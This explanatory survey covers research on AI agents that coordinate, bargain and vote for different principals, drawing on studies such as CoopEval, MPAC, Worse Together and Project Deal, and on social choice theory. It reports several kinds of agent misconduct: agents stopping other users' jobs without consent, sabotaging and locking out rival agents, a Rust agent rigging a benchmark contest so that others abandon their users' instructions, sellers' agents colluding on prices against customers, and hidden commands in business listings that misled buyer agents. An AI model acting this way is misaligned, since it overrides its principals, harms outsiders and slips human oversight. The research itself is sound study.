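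| Device | How it works here | What a lone defector gets | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A lone defector pays the other player 2 points | 1 instead of 2 | Enforceable payments |
| Deposit | Both players deposit 2 points and lose them if they defect | 1 instead of 2 | A trusted holder |
| Mediator | A third party cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player that delegates alone | 1 instead of 2 | A mediator that keeps to its published plan |
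| Repetition | The other player cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 7 instead of 10 on average, if each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another | The same partners meeting again |
| Reputation | Later partners see a player's record and can refuse to cooperate | Less in later games | Reliable records and identities |

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared all of these except deposits in experiments with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest undermines cooperation. In the contract and mediator conditions, each player first proposed a contract or a plan for the mediator, and the players then voted to choose one.

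In the results below, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Device | All models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
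| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can sustain cooperation among rational players, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But these devices can't guarantee cooperation, because if everyone else always defects, a rational player will too. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used each device. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to delegate to the mediator, which is why contracts led in the first column. In the reputation games, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so partners' records did little to encourage cooperation.

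Contracts also moved points between players. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. A contract can thus make cooperation worthwhile while giving one side most of the benefit. Sellers could also use the same devices to enforce an agreement to keep prices high, a kind of collusion that Tewolde and colleagues warn about.

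The study is good evidence that models from 2025 can use enforceable agreements, but it tested little bargaining. Each player made one proposal, with no counter-offers, and all players knew everyone's payoffs. The software enforced contracts perfectly, and the mediators always followed their plans. In a contract between companies, someone would have to collect the payment and decide whether an agent had defected.

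### MPAC

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol that could support some of this negotiation between agents with different principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. It argues that MCP and A2A assume a single principal controls all the agents. That claim is too strong for A2A, which a restaurant's agent can use to deal with an independent supplier's agent. But neither MCP nor A2A provides a standard way to report that two agents' plans conflict.

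MPAC has 21 types of message, which pass through a central coordinator. Suppose Alice's agent wants to fix a security flaw in a program, while Bob's wants to reorganise some of the same files:

1. Both agents announce their intents before changing anything. An intent includes an objective, the files it will affect, a priority and an expiry time.
2. The coordinator compares the lists of files. If they overlap, it sends both agents a conflict report with a category and a severity.
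3. The agents reply that they have seen, accept or dispute the report, and can add reasons in ordinary language.
4. If they can't agree, either can refer the conflict to an arbiter, which may be a person or another agent. The coordinator rejects decisions from anyone without the authority to make them.
5. If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes to them.

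The freeze works like a disagreement point. It harms Alice more than Bob, because her security flaw stays open while his files only stay untidy. In a hard bargain, Bob's agent could exploit this by stalling. MPAC allows proposals for particular changes but has no rules for concessions, compensation or dividing a gain, so it leaves the bargaining to the models.

Qian and colleagues implemented the protocol in two programming languages and ran seven demonstrations. In the Alice and Bob demonstration, both agents independently concluded that the security fix should go first. In another, three agents planned a family's five-day trip. The father's agent proposed camping on days two and three, and the mother's proposed a $220 guesthouse for day two. The agents settled on the guesthouse for day two and camping for day three. Claude models controlled the agents in all the demonstrations. Nobody measured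 whether the deals were efficient or whether a less accommodating agent would have got more.

Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing related parts of a program. The review took 132 seconds when the agents worked in turn and a person mediated, and 27 seconds with MPAC. They ran each version only once. The agents worked in parallel only with MPAC, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the protocol. The researchers tested enforcement more thoroughly, with 66 attempts to get round the rules, such as an agent appointing itself arbiter. But the design relies on an honest coordinator, and its defences against lying participants are incomplete.

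### Concord and Mycelium

According to VentureBeat, Concord, the companion to Outshift's Accord protocol, also supports negotiation when agents' aims diverge during a task, and Outshift has published its code. SuperDataScience's *Connection Is Not Cognition* (2026), which accompanies a podcast interview with Pandey, describes Concord as one of the tools for correcting agents while they work. Neither source specifies what an offer contains, who has to concede or what happens if the agents fail to agree. Neither gives test results, so Concord's ability to settle a conflict remains its developer's claim.

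Mycelium's *Adaptive Agent Coordination* describes an open-source system with a more explicit procedure. Agents join a "room" and state their goals. A mediating program turns their statements into a list of issues, such as budget and timeline, and drafts several options for each. The agents then take turns proposing a combination of options and accepting or rejecting it, until they agree or run out of time. So far, the system runs only on a single computer.

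This is close to Rubinstein's alternating offers, but the mediator can influence the outcome through the options it offers. If it offered A and B only 30, 50 or 70 hours for A, they could not choose 40 for A and 60 for B. Letting the agents add their own options would reduce this risk. Mycelium reports no comparison with agents that bargain in ordinary messages, which would be the simplest test of whether the procedure helps.

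## What happens when agents act for different people

Agents with different principals often compete for something shared, such as a budget, a calendar or a good price. Even if each agent follows its instructions, the people they act for can do badly. An experimenter can judge the outcome by the total value for all the principals, by what each one gets, or by the effect on outsiders such as customers. An outcome can look good by one of these measures and bad by another.

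### A budget that runs out overnight

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared three arrangements of agents in 77 scenarios. A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request. In a silent team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can't message each other. A peer team is the same except that the agents can message each other. Current models could easily handle each request on its own, so differences between the arrangements should come from coordination.

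In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens for a night's work on a computing cluster:

| Researcher | Work | Tokens needed | What the researcher told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests for a product launch | 72 million | Executives will use them on Monday, and every missing test will raise a question |
| Viktor | 10 experiments for a paper | 54 million | Prioritise them tonight, though the later ones add less |
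| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need to |
| Rosa | A two-stage build for a later experiment | 90 million | Friday is fine |

The jobs start automatically and need 288 million tokens in total. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which together need 99 million. But if every job runs, the budget runs out in a little over five hours, and each researcher's work takes about 15 hours, so doing nothing is bad for everybody. Any agent can stop any job, including another user's, and a log records who did it.

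Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best achievable value. Over 25 scenarios with 4 to 16 users, peer teams of Claude Opus 5 agents averaged 30%, and an Opus 5 coordinator averaged 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, peer teams scored 12% and the coordinator 32%. Silent teams scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As team size rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also started later and spent more of their tokens on jobs that never finished. Of these problems, the wasted tokens were most strongly linked to the larger teams' lower scores.

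GPT and Qwen agents often went too far in the other direction, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a measure of total value rewards behaviour that some users would object to. Rosa might not mind if another agent cancelled her build, but Viktor would probably object to losing his experiments.

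### Software releases, patients and group dinners

Coordinators also did better in the other three environments. The table shows each arrangement's average result as a percentage of the best possible:

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 peer team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
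| Clinic, facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts scattered | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group orders and bookings | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In the software release, four users each want a correction included before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all. In one scenario, testing all four would take 130 minutes and only 105 remain, so the best plan is to drop the least valuable correction. Coordinators almost always processed the corrections in order of value, while peer teams processed only 19 to 49% of pairs of corrections in that order.

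In the clinic, urgent patients phone on a morning when every appointment is taken. An agent has to move a routine patient to make room, then rebook that patient. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 members. An urgent patient counts as a success only if the agent books the visit in time and the displaced patient gets a new appointment.

One caller, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin, and a dentist has just prescribed him an antibiotic that interacts with it. He needs a blood test that day. In the "assembled" version, he explains all this in one call. In the "scattered" version, he only asks to move next week's routine test. His daughter later mentions the antibiotic to another agent while calling about her own inhaler, so someone has to connect the two calls.

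Scattering the facts affected the models very differently. GPT-5.6-sol's peer team trailed the coordinator by 4 percentage points when the facts came in one call (93% against 97%) and by 36 when they were scattered (57% against 93%). Poor information sharing probably explains most of that loss. Opus 5 teams trailed by about the same amount in both versions, so their main problem must be something else. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the patient had them when it took its last action in 57%. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient, and Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

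Teams sometimes did worse when agents could message each other. In the runs available for both arrangements, Opus 5 succeeded with 81.0% of patients in silent teams and 69.5% in peer teams. Qwen3.8-max succeeded with 80.9% in silent teams and 76.5% in peer teams. Only GPT-5.6-terra did worse without messages, by about three points. The silent agents could all still read and write notes on patients' records, and for this task those shared records seem to have mostly replaced messages. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish why Opus 5 did worse with messages.

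In the last environment, personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip for 4 to 16 people. One user makes a request that affects the others, and the run succeeds if the final order respects it. For example, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks that none of the money be spent on specially certified dishes for him, because two ordinary gluten-free sides are enough. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90.

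Teams often placed the order before reading the messages about it. In 94 to 99% of completed orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the request in context in only 47 to 67%. Agents respected the request 56 to 68% of the time when they had it in context, compared with 19 to 36% when they didn't, so even receiving the message in time often wasn't enough to change the order. In 65 to 77% of runs, an agent also made a change that went directly against the request. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support, although the researchers used another model to identify these claims.

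### Where the fault lies

Different remedies worked in different environments, so the teams' problems probably don't have a single cause.

With the computing budget, the teams needed someone to rank the jobs. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. When leads were told to rank jobs strictly by value, their teams beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. That comparison is unfair to the coordinator, because every lead was told to spend the tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". In the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priorities reached about 97% of the best possible value without a lead.

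In the clinic, the strongest set of instructions told each agent not to send an urgent patient away with any alternative to a visit that day, to act on what it learned about a patient from another caller, and to book the visit before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Their coordinators had succeeded 84.3% and 74.2% of the time, but without the new instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better.

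The team members, their users and their means of communication stayed the same, so having separate agents can't have made most of the original loss unavoidable. For Opus 5, the rule about visits that day was decisive. All three sets of instructions the researchers tried included it, and all three brought the success rate to between 93.8% and 95.4%. Sonnet 5 also needed to be told to use information from other callers. Both models already had a procedure that required them to move routine patients to make room for sicker ones, but they didn't follow it through.

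For the group orders, the timing of messages mattered most. The researchers repeated failed runs with and without changes to the ordering software. With no change, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 45.5% of repeats, which shows how much luck was involved. Letting only a designated lead place the order barely raised success, to 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%. House rules in the prompt helped less than this check. In a separate test with new runs, they raised Opus 5's success from 44% to 58%, still far below the coordinator's 88%.

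These results are encouraging for developers, because a rule or a software check can recover much of the loss. But the environments are easier than many real conflicts. The users are honest about how much their requests matter, as Rosa is when she says that Friday is fine. A user who expected the lead to rank jobs by importance would have a reason to exaggerate, just as a buyer has a reason to understate what an item is worth. The clinic also has an agreed rule for deciding between patients, which two competing companies would lack. Paliskara and colleagues selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could mostly solve, so the results may overstate a coordinator's advantage in clinics generally.

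### Bargaining on somebody's behalf

Agents that bargain need a different test from agents that divide up work. *Worse Together* mostly measures the group's result, but a buyer who hires an agent wants a low price even if the seller loses out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore judges an agent by whether it advances the interests of the person it acts for. An agent can create value, hand it to the other side, or destroy it by delaying a deal or accepting one that is worse than no deal.

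Language models are known to give value away when they negotiate. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while programs that calculated their expected gains often refused. Total gains could be similar even when behaviour was very different, so an agent may negotiate poorly even when the total is good. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* describes an extreme case called echoing. In its illustrative example, a customer's agent asks for a full refund on shoes that don't fit, then praises the shop's 15% fee, and finally agrees that the customer should keep the shoes and pay 25%. Salesforce says it has seen echoing in its tests, but the article gives no figures.

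*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) tested what makes an agent bargain well. In the study, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is long out of date. Each agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In the tenancy and the job offer, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

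Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, which gave them more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, but they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. These are correlations, and people who wrote warmer instructions may also have differed in other ways.

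The agent that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing their positions. They rated their experience of dealing with it among the worst 4% in the competition. That would matter to a company that wants to deal with the same supplier again, though it may not matter to somebody selling a single chair. Before bargaining, the best agent overall worked out its goals, its limits and what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and did better than 93% of agents at claiming value and 99% at creating it.

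### Whether users notice a weaker agent

Every agent in that competition used the same model, so the results couldn't show how much an agent gains from a stronger one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

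The researchers also ran three more versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This table compares the two:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more for the same item | 0.030 |
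| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less for the same item | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. These price differences are substantial, since the median price was only $12. On average, an item sold by Opus to Haiku would cost about $5 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

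The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is weak evidence that users can't tell the difference, because a sample of 28 is usually too small to detect a real preference of that size. The fairness ratings are more persuasive. People may have had no clear idea what a used bicycle should cost, and a single deal gave them no other price to compare.

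In *Project Deal*, asking an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly affect whether people sold their items or the prices they got. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that users' instructions affect how well their agents do. Instructions also mattered in the negotiation competition, but people had tested and refined those, whereas *Project Deal* relied on interviews of less than ten minutes.

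A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices trade books through their agents. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model mattered more than the instructions. But most problems arose because agents had too little information about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger negotiating doesn't help if the agent is bargaining for a book its user doesn't want.

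This complicates the question of whether users should check their agents' offers. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with help from an AI that advised them, coached them or acted for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own did, but people it advised or coached often changed or ignored its suggestions and lost some of this benefit. The results suggest individuals also did better by delegating, though the evidence for that is weaker. Changing a better proposal is a mistake in an experiment that scores every outcome, but in a real purchase it may correct the agent's misunderstanding of what the user wants.

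### Markets with many agents

A shopper's agent also has to find a good seller before it can bargain. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to study the whole process. Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants, and each has an agent. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and services, and pays for one of the offers. The customer's gain is

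V × F − P

where V is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets all the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer gains $22 by buying it for $18 at a suitable restaurant. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they asked for, they lose the $18.

When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse with a more realistic search. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

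Agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and mostly ignored the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first typically made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to win the sale. These figures don't measure customers' losses, because a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But the agents' preference for first offers does give businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better meals or lower prices.

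Some businesses in the simulation also lied about awards and reviews, or put hidden commands for other agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and several small open models often paid the dishonest businesses. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The results still show that an agent's mistakes can lose its customer money even when the agent has no conflicting loyalty.

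### Instructions that cannot all succeed

Buyers and sellers can at least walk away from each other. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic studied agents that could not all succeed. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers watched each run for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

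With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by forcibly shutting the others out, all but one gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended.

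In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. They cleaned up the damage, explained the problem and asked a person to decide. But the 98% measures only how the conflicts ended. Agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before they negotiated, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean a model is safe to leave alone with a real company's server. Anthropic concludes that being more capable doesn't by itself make a model more cooperative.

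In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest instead of asking a person. They agreed to benchmark the program in each programming language and keep the fastest version. The agent working in Rust looked for benchmarks that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the others handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

The contest ended the conflict between the agents, who agreed on a rule and followed it. But the users had asked for particular languages and had not agreed to a contest over speed. One of them might have needed a language that their colleagues could maintain, for example. An agreement between agents settles a conflict between their principals only if the agents have the authority to make it.

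### Deals that harm everyone else

Agents can also harm each other's principals without ever disagreeing. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs. Trying more often makes sense for one agent but fails when every agent does it, as copies of the same model tend to.

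Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where the agents could agree on limits might prevent this. In another experiment, however, agents used such a channel against their customers. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of this situation, Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to what they pay for the product.

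With a private channel, the sellers' agents began to cooperate almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The agents were serving their principals well, since each seller was better off than in a price war. But customers, who had no part in the agreement, paid higher prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and reports that the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public list. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because strong competition also drives sellers towards the same price. The test is how far that price stays above the wholesale cost, which Anthropic's article doesn't give. If the agents did keep prices high this way, banning private messages between sellers' agents would not be enough to protect customers, and a regulator would also have to compare prices with costs.

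## Forming one decision or goal from many

The sellers' agents that kept prices high acted together, but each still pursued only its own profit. A group has its own judgement or goal if something combines its members' views into one view that the group acts on. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs about how things are and aims for how they should be, and uses those beliefs to pursue those aims. The beliefs have to be reasonably consistent, because a group that accepts a claim and its opposite can justify any action. Members can have a joint intention, with duties to each other, and still lack a procedure that gives consistent answers.

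### Three agents and a discharge

Suppose three agents at a hospital advise on whether a patient can go home. The hospital's rule is to discharge the patient if, and only if, the infection has cleared and somebody can provide care at home. The agents have read different records and reach these judgements:

| Agent | Has the infection cleared? | Is there care at home? | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|---|
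| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each agent follows the rule, the majority votes break it by accepting both conditions for discharge but rejecting the discharge. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If another agent asked why the patient has to stay, the group's answers on the two conditions would support discharge instead.

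List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent judgements that the members might hold.
- Every member counts equally, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
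- The group takes a position on every proposition, and its positions are consistent.

The table is enough to prove this for three agents. Exactly two accept that the infection has cleared, exactly two that there is care at home, and exactly two that the patient should stay. If the group treats all members and all claims equally, it has to accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the hospital's rule. Rejecting them also breaks it, because the patient would go home with an infection and nobody to provide care.

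A group therefore has to give something up:

| What the group gives up | Procedure | Result for this patient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of propositions | Vote on the two conditions and derive the decision | Discharge | Two of the three agents think the decision is wrong |
| A position on the conditions | Vote only on the decision | Stay | The group can't give a reason |
| Equal influence | B decides about the infection because it read the laboratory results, and C decides about care because it contacted the family | Discharge | One agent's mistake can decide the case |
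| A position on everything | Accept only what more than two-thirds of the members accept | No position | The group may be unable to act |

Voting on the conditions suits agents that have to explain their decisions, because a person can check each reason separately. But it also gives B a motive to lie. B thinks the patient should stay and can get that result by falsely reporting that the infection hasn't cleared.

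Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule that doesn't involve chance and lets three or more options win, either one voter decides alone or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose nine agents choose a supplier, and the one with the most votes wins. Four agents prefer X, three prefer Y, and two prefer Z but would rather have Y than X. If everyone votes honestly, X wins with four votes. If the two supporters of Z vote for Y, then Y wins with five. Agents can't gain by voting dishonestly in a majority vote between two options, or when the group takes the median of their votes on a number, such as a price, and each agent wants the result to be as close as possible to the figure it prefers.

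### Adding up goals

Goals need a different method, since people can want different things without any of them being wrong. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that a few assumptions leave only one way to combine them:

1. Each member's preferences follow the standard rules for choosing under risk, so a number Uᵢ can represent how good each outcome is for member i, and the member prefers whatever has the highest average.
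2. The group's preferences follow the same rules.
3. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The group's goal must then be a weighted sum of its members' goals, apart from a constant:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

A further assumption, that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, rules out a group that works against everybody. *Worse Together* used a sum of this kind, with equal weights, when it scored teams by the total value of the finished jobs.

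The theorem doesn't determine the weights or provide a way to compare one member's units with another's, so a developer who writes "maximise total benefit" into a coordinator's prompt still has to decide how much each user's benefit counts.

The second assumption is the most controversial. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one appointment. With equal weights, giving it to the first patient has the same expected total as tossing a coin. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin is fairer because it gives both patients a chance. If he is right, a group can reasonably break the rules that each member should follow when choosing for themselves.

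### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's sum also stops working when the members hold different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals who build a machine to act for both of them. He looks for policies that are Pareto efficient when each principal judges them by their own beliefs. If the machine can choose between policies at random, a policy is efficient exactly when it maximises

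w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights, where E₁ is an average calculated with the first principal's beliefs and E₂ with the second's. It follows that the machine has to change the weights as it learns. After each observation, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that this principal had given to the observation.

Suppose two clinics own an agent that allocates 100 hours on a shared scanner. Clinic A thinks there is an 80% chance of a flu outbreak next month, and clinic B thinks the chance is 20%. They start with equal weights, and the outbreak arrives:

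| | Starting weight | Probability given to an outbreak | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Clinic B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.5. Without an outbreak, B would have ended up with 0.8 and A with 0.2.

Both clinics would agree to this in advance because it works like a bet. If every hour is worth the same to each clinic, with or without an outbreak, the efficient policy gives all 100 hours to whichever clinic predicted better. Each clinic thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 80 hours, compared with 50 from an equal split. If each extra hour is worth less than the last, the bet is smaller. With a logarithmic value, for example, the winner gets 80 hours and the loser 20.

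When the principals share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the policy reduces to Harsanyi's sum. When their beliefs differ, Critch assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs but keeps their own. The policy also has to bind both principals, because the losing clinic would want to renegotiate as soon as the outbreak arrived.

There is also a moral objection. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this sort of agreement spurious unanimity, since both sides want the bet only because they disagree about the odds. The bet adds no scanner time to the 100 hours available. Two companies may be free to gamble with their own shares, but a hospital's coordinator shouldn't give patients less care because they guessed wrong about the flu.

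### Why copies of one model add little

Groups also vote to correct each other's mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 why this can succeed. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The majority is right only 70% of the time when the agents always make the same mistakes, so the other four add cost without improving accuracy.

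Most groups fall between these extremes. If five agents, each 70% accurate, give identical answers to half of the questions and independent answers to the rest, their majority is right 77% of the time. Even an unlimited number of such agents couldn't get above 85%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. A developer can check for correlated errors by counting how often two agents are wrong about the same question. If both are 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on 9% of questions.

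Anthropic found more signs that copies of a model behave alike. In a writing workshop where nobody suggested a subject, several agents in different runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, more than half chose either a program that renders images by tracing light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

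The repeated project failures are stronger evidence than the shared taste in titles that agents will give the same wrong answer to a factual question, but neither proves it. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Facts that only one agent has

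Agents with different information should make a better group than identical copies, if they share what they know. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a choice in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate X, and each also knows a different strength of candidate Y. X looks better to each agent, but when they pool what they know, Y has four strengths and X has three.

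Anthropic ran 400 such episodes with each model, covering decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property. In each episode, four agents discussed the choice and voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, and 17 to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups' errors came almost entirely from how the agents shared and weighed evidence rather than from poor reasoning about it.

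Four agents voting at random would pick the better option by a majority in 31% of episodes, because a two-two tie isn't a majority. Most of the models scored about the same or worse after discussion. Groups of people make the same mistake. They talk mainly about what everyone already knows, and somebody with a decisive fact either doesn't mention it or gives up once the others seem to agree.

Telling agents to be more sceptical would help against a lying scout, as in the experiment on false reports, but it would also make them dismiss the one colleague who knew something decisive. Anthropic compares the problem with a court, which discounts witnesses who have something to gain but still protects a lone witness. A simpler precaution would be to have each agent list its evidence before any of them states a preference. The group would then see all four points in Y's favour before a consensus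 for X could form.

### The 75% figure

The sponsored article in VentureBeat cites no study for Outshift's claim that 75% of its debates ended in agreement on a wrong outcome. It links to the Berkeley study of why multi-agent systems fail, but for a separate claim about misaligned goals. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a piece by the custom-content arm of MIT Technology Review that repeats the 75% figure and describes an experiment with ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together. Every session had at least one case where agents misread each other, checked nothing and reached a false consensus. Accuracy was 98% in sessions with one such failure, 81% with two and 16% with three.

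Outshift doesn't seem to have published the study behind the 75%, so the figure is a company's statement in sponsored text. It's also unclear whether debate caused the failures, since the questions may have been so hard that all five agents started with a wrong answer. A more useful figure would cover only debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer, and compare the result with a vote taken before the debate. The cause is similarly unclear in the ChatDev results, since harder tasks could produce both more misunderstandings and more errors.

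In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate among copies of one model amplified errors, and that the group often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single model working alone. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weaker agent to a debate with a stronger one can make the result worse than no debate at all. So mixing models, which should make errors less correlated, isn't enough if the stronger agent defers to the weaker one.

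Research gives less support to Outshift's claim about cost. Pandey told VentureBeat that teams which give in early use fewer tokens, so a failed run can look efficient. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang) found that agents which reinforce each other's answers need more rounds to reach consensus, which raises the cost. A manager therefore can't judge from the cost whether the answer is right.

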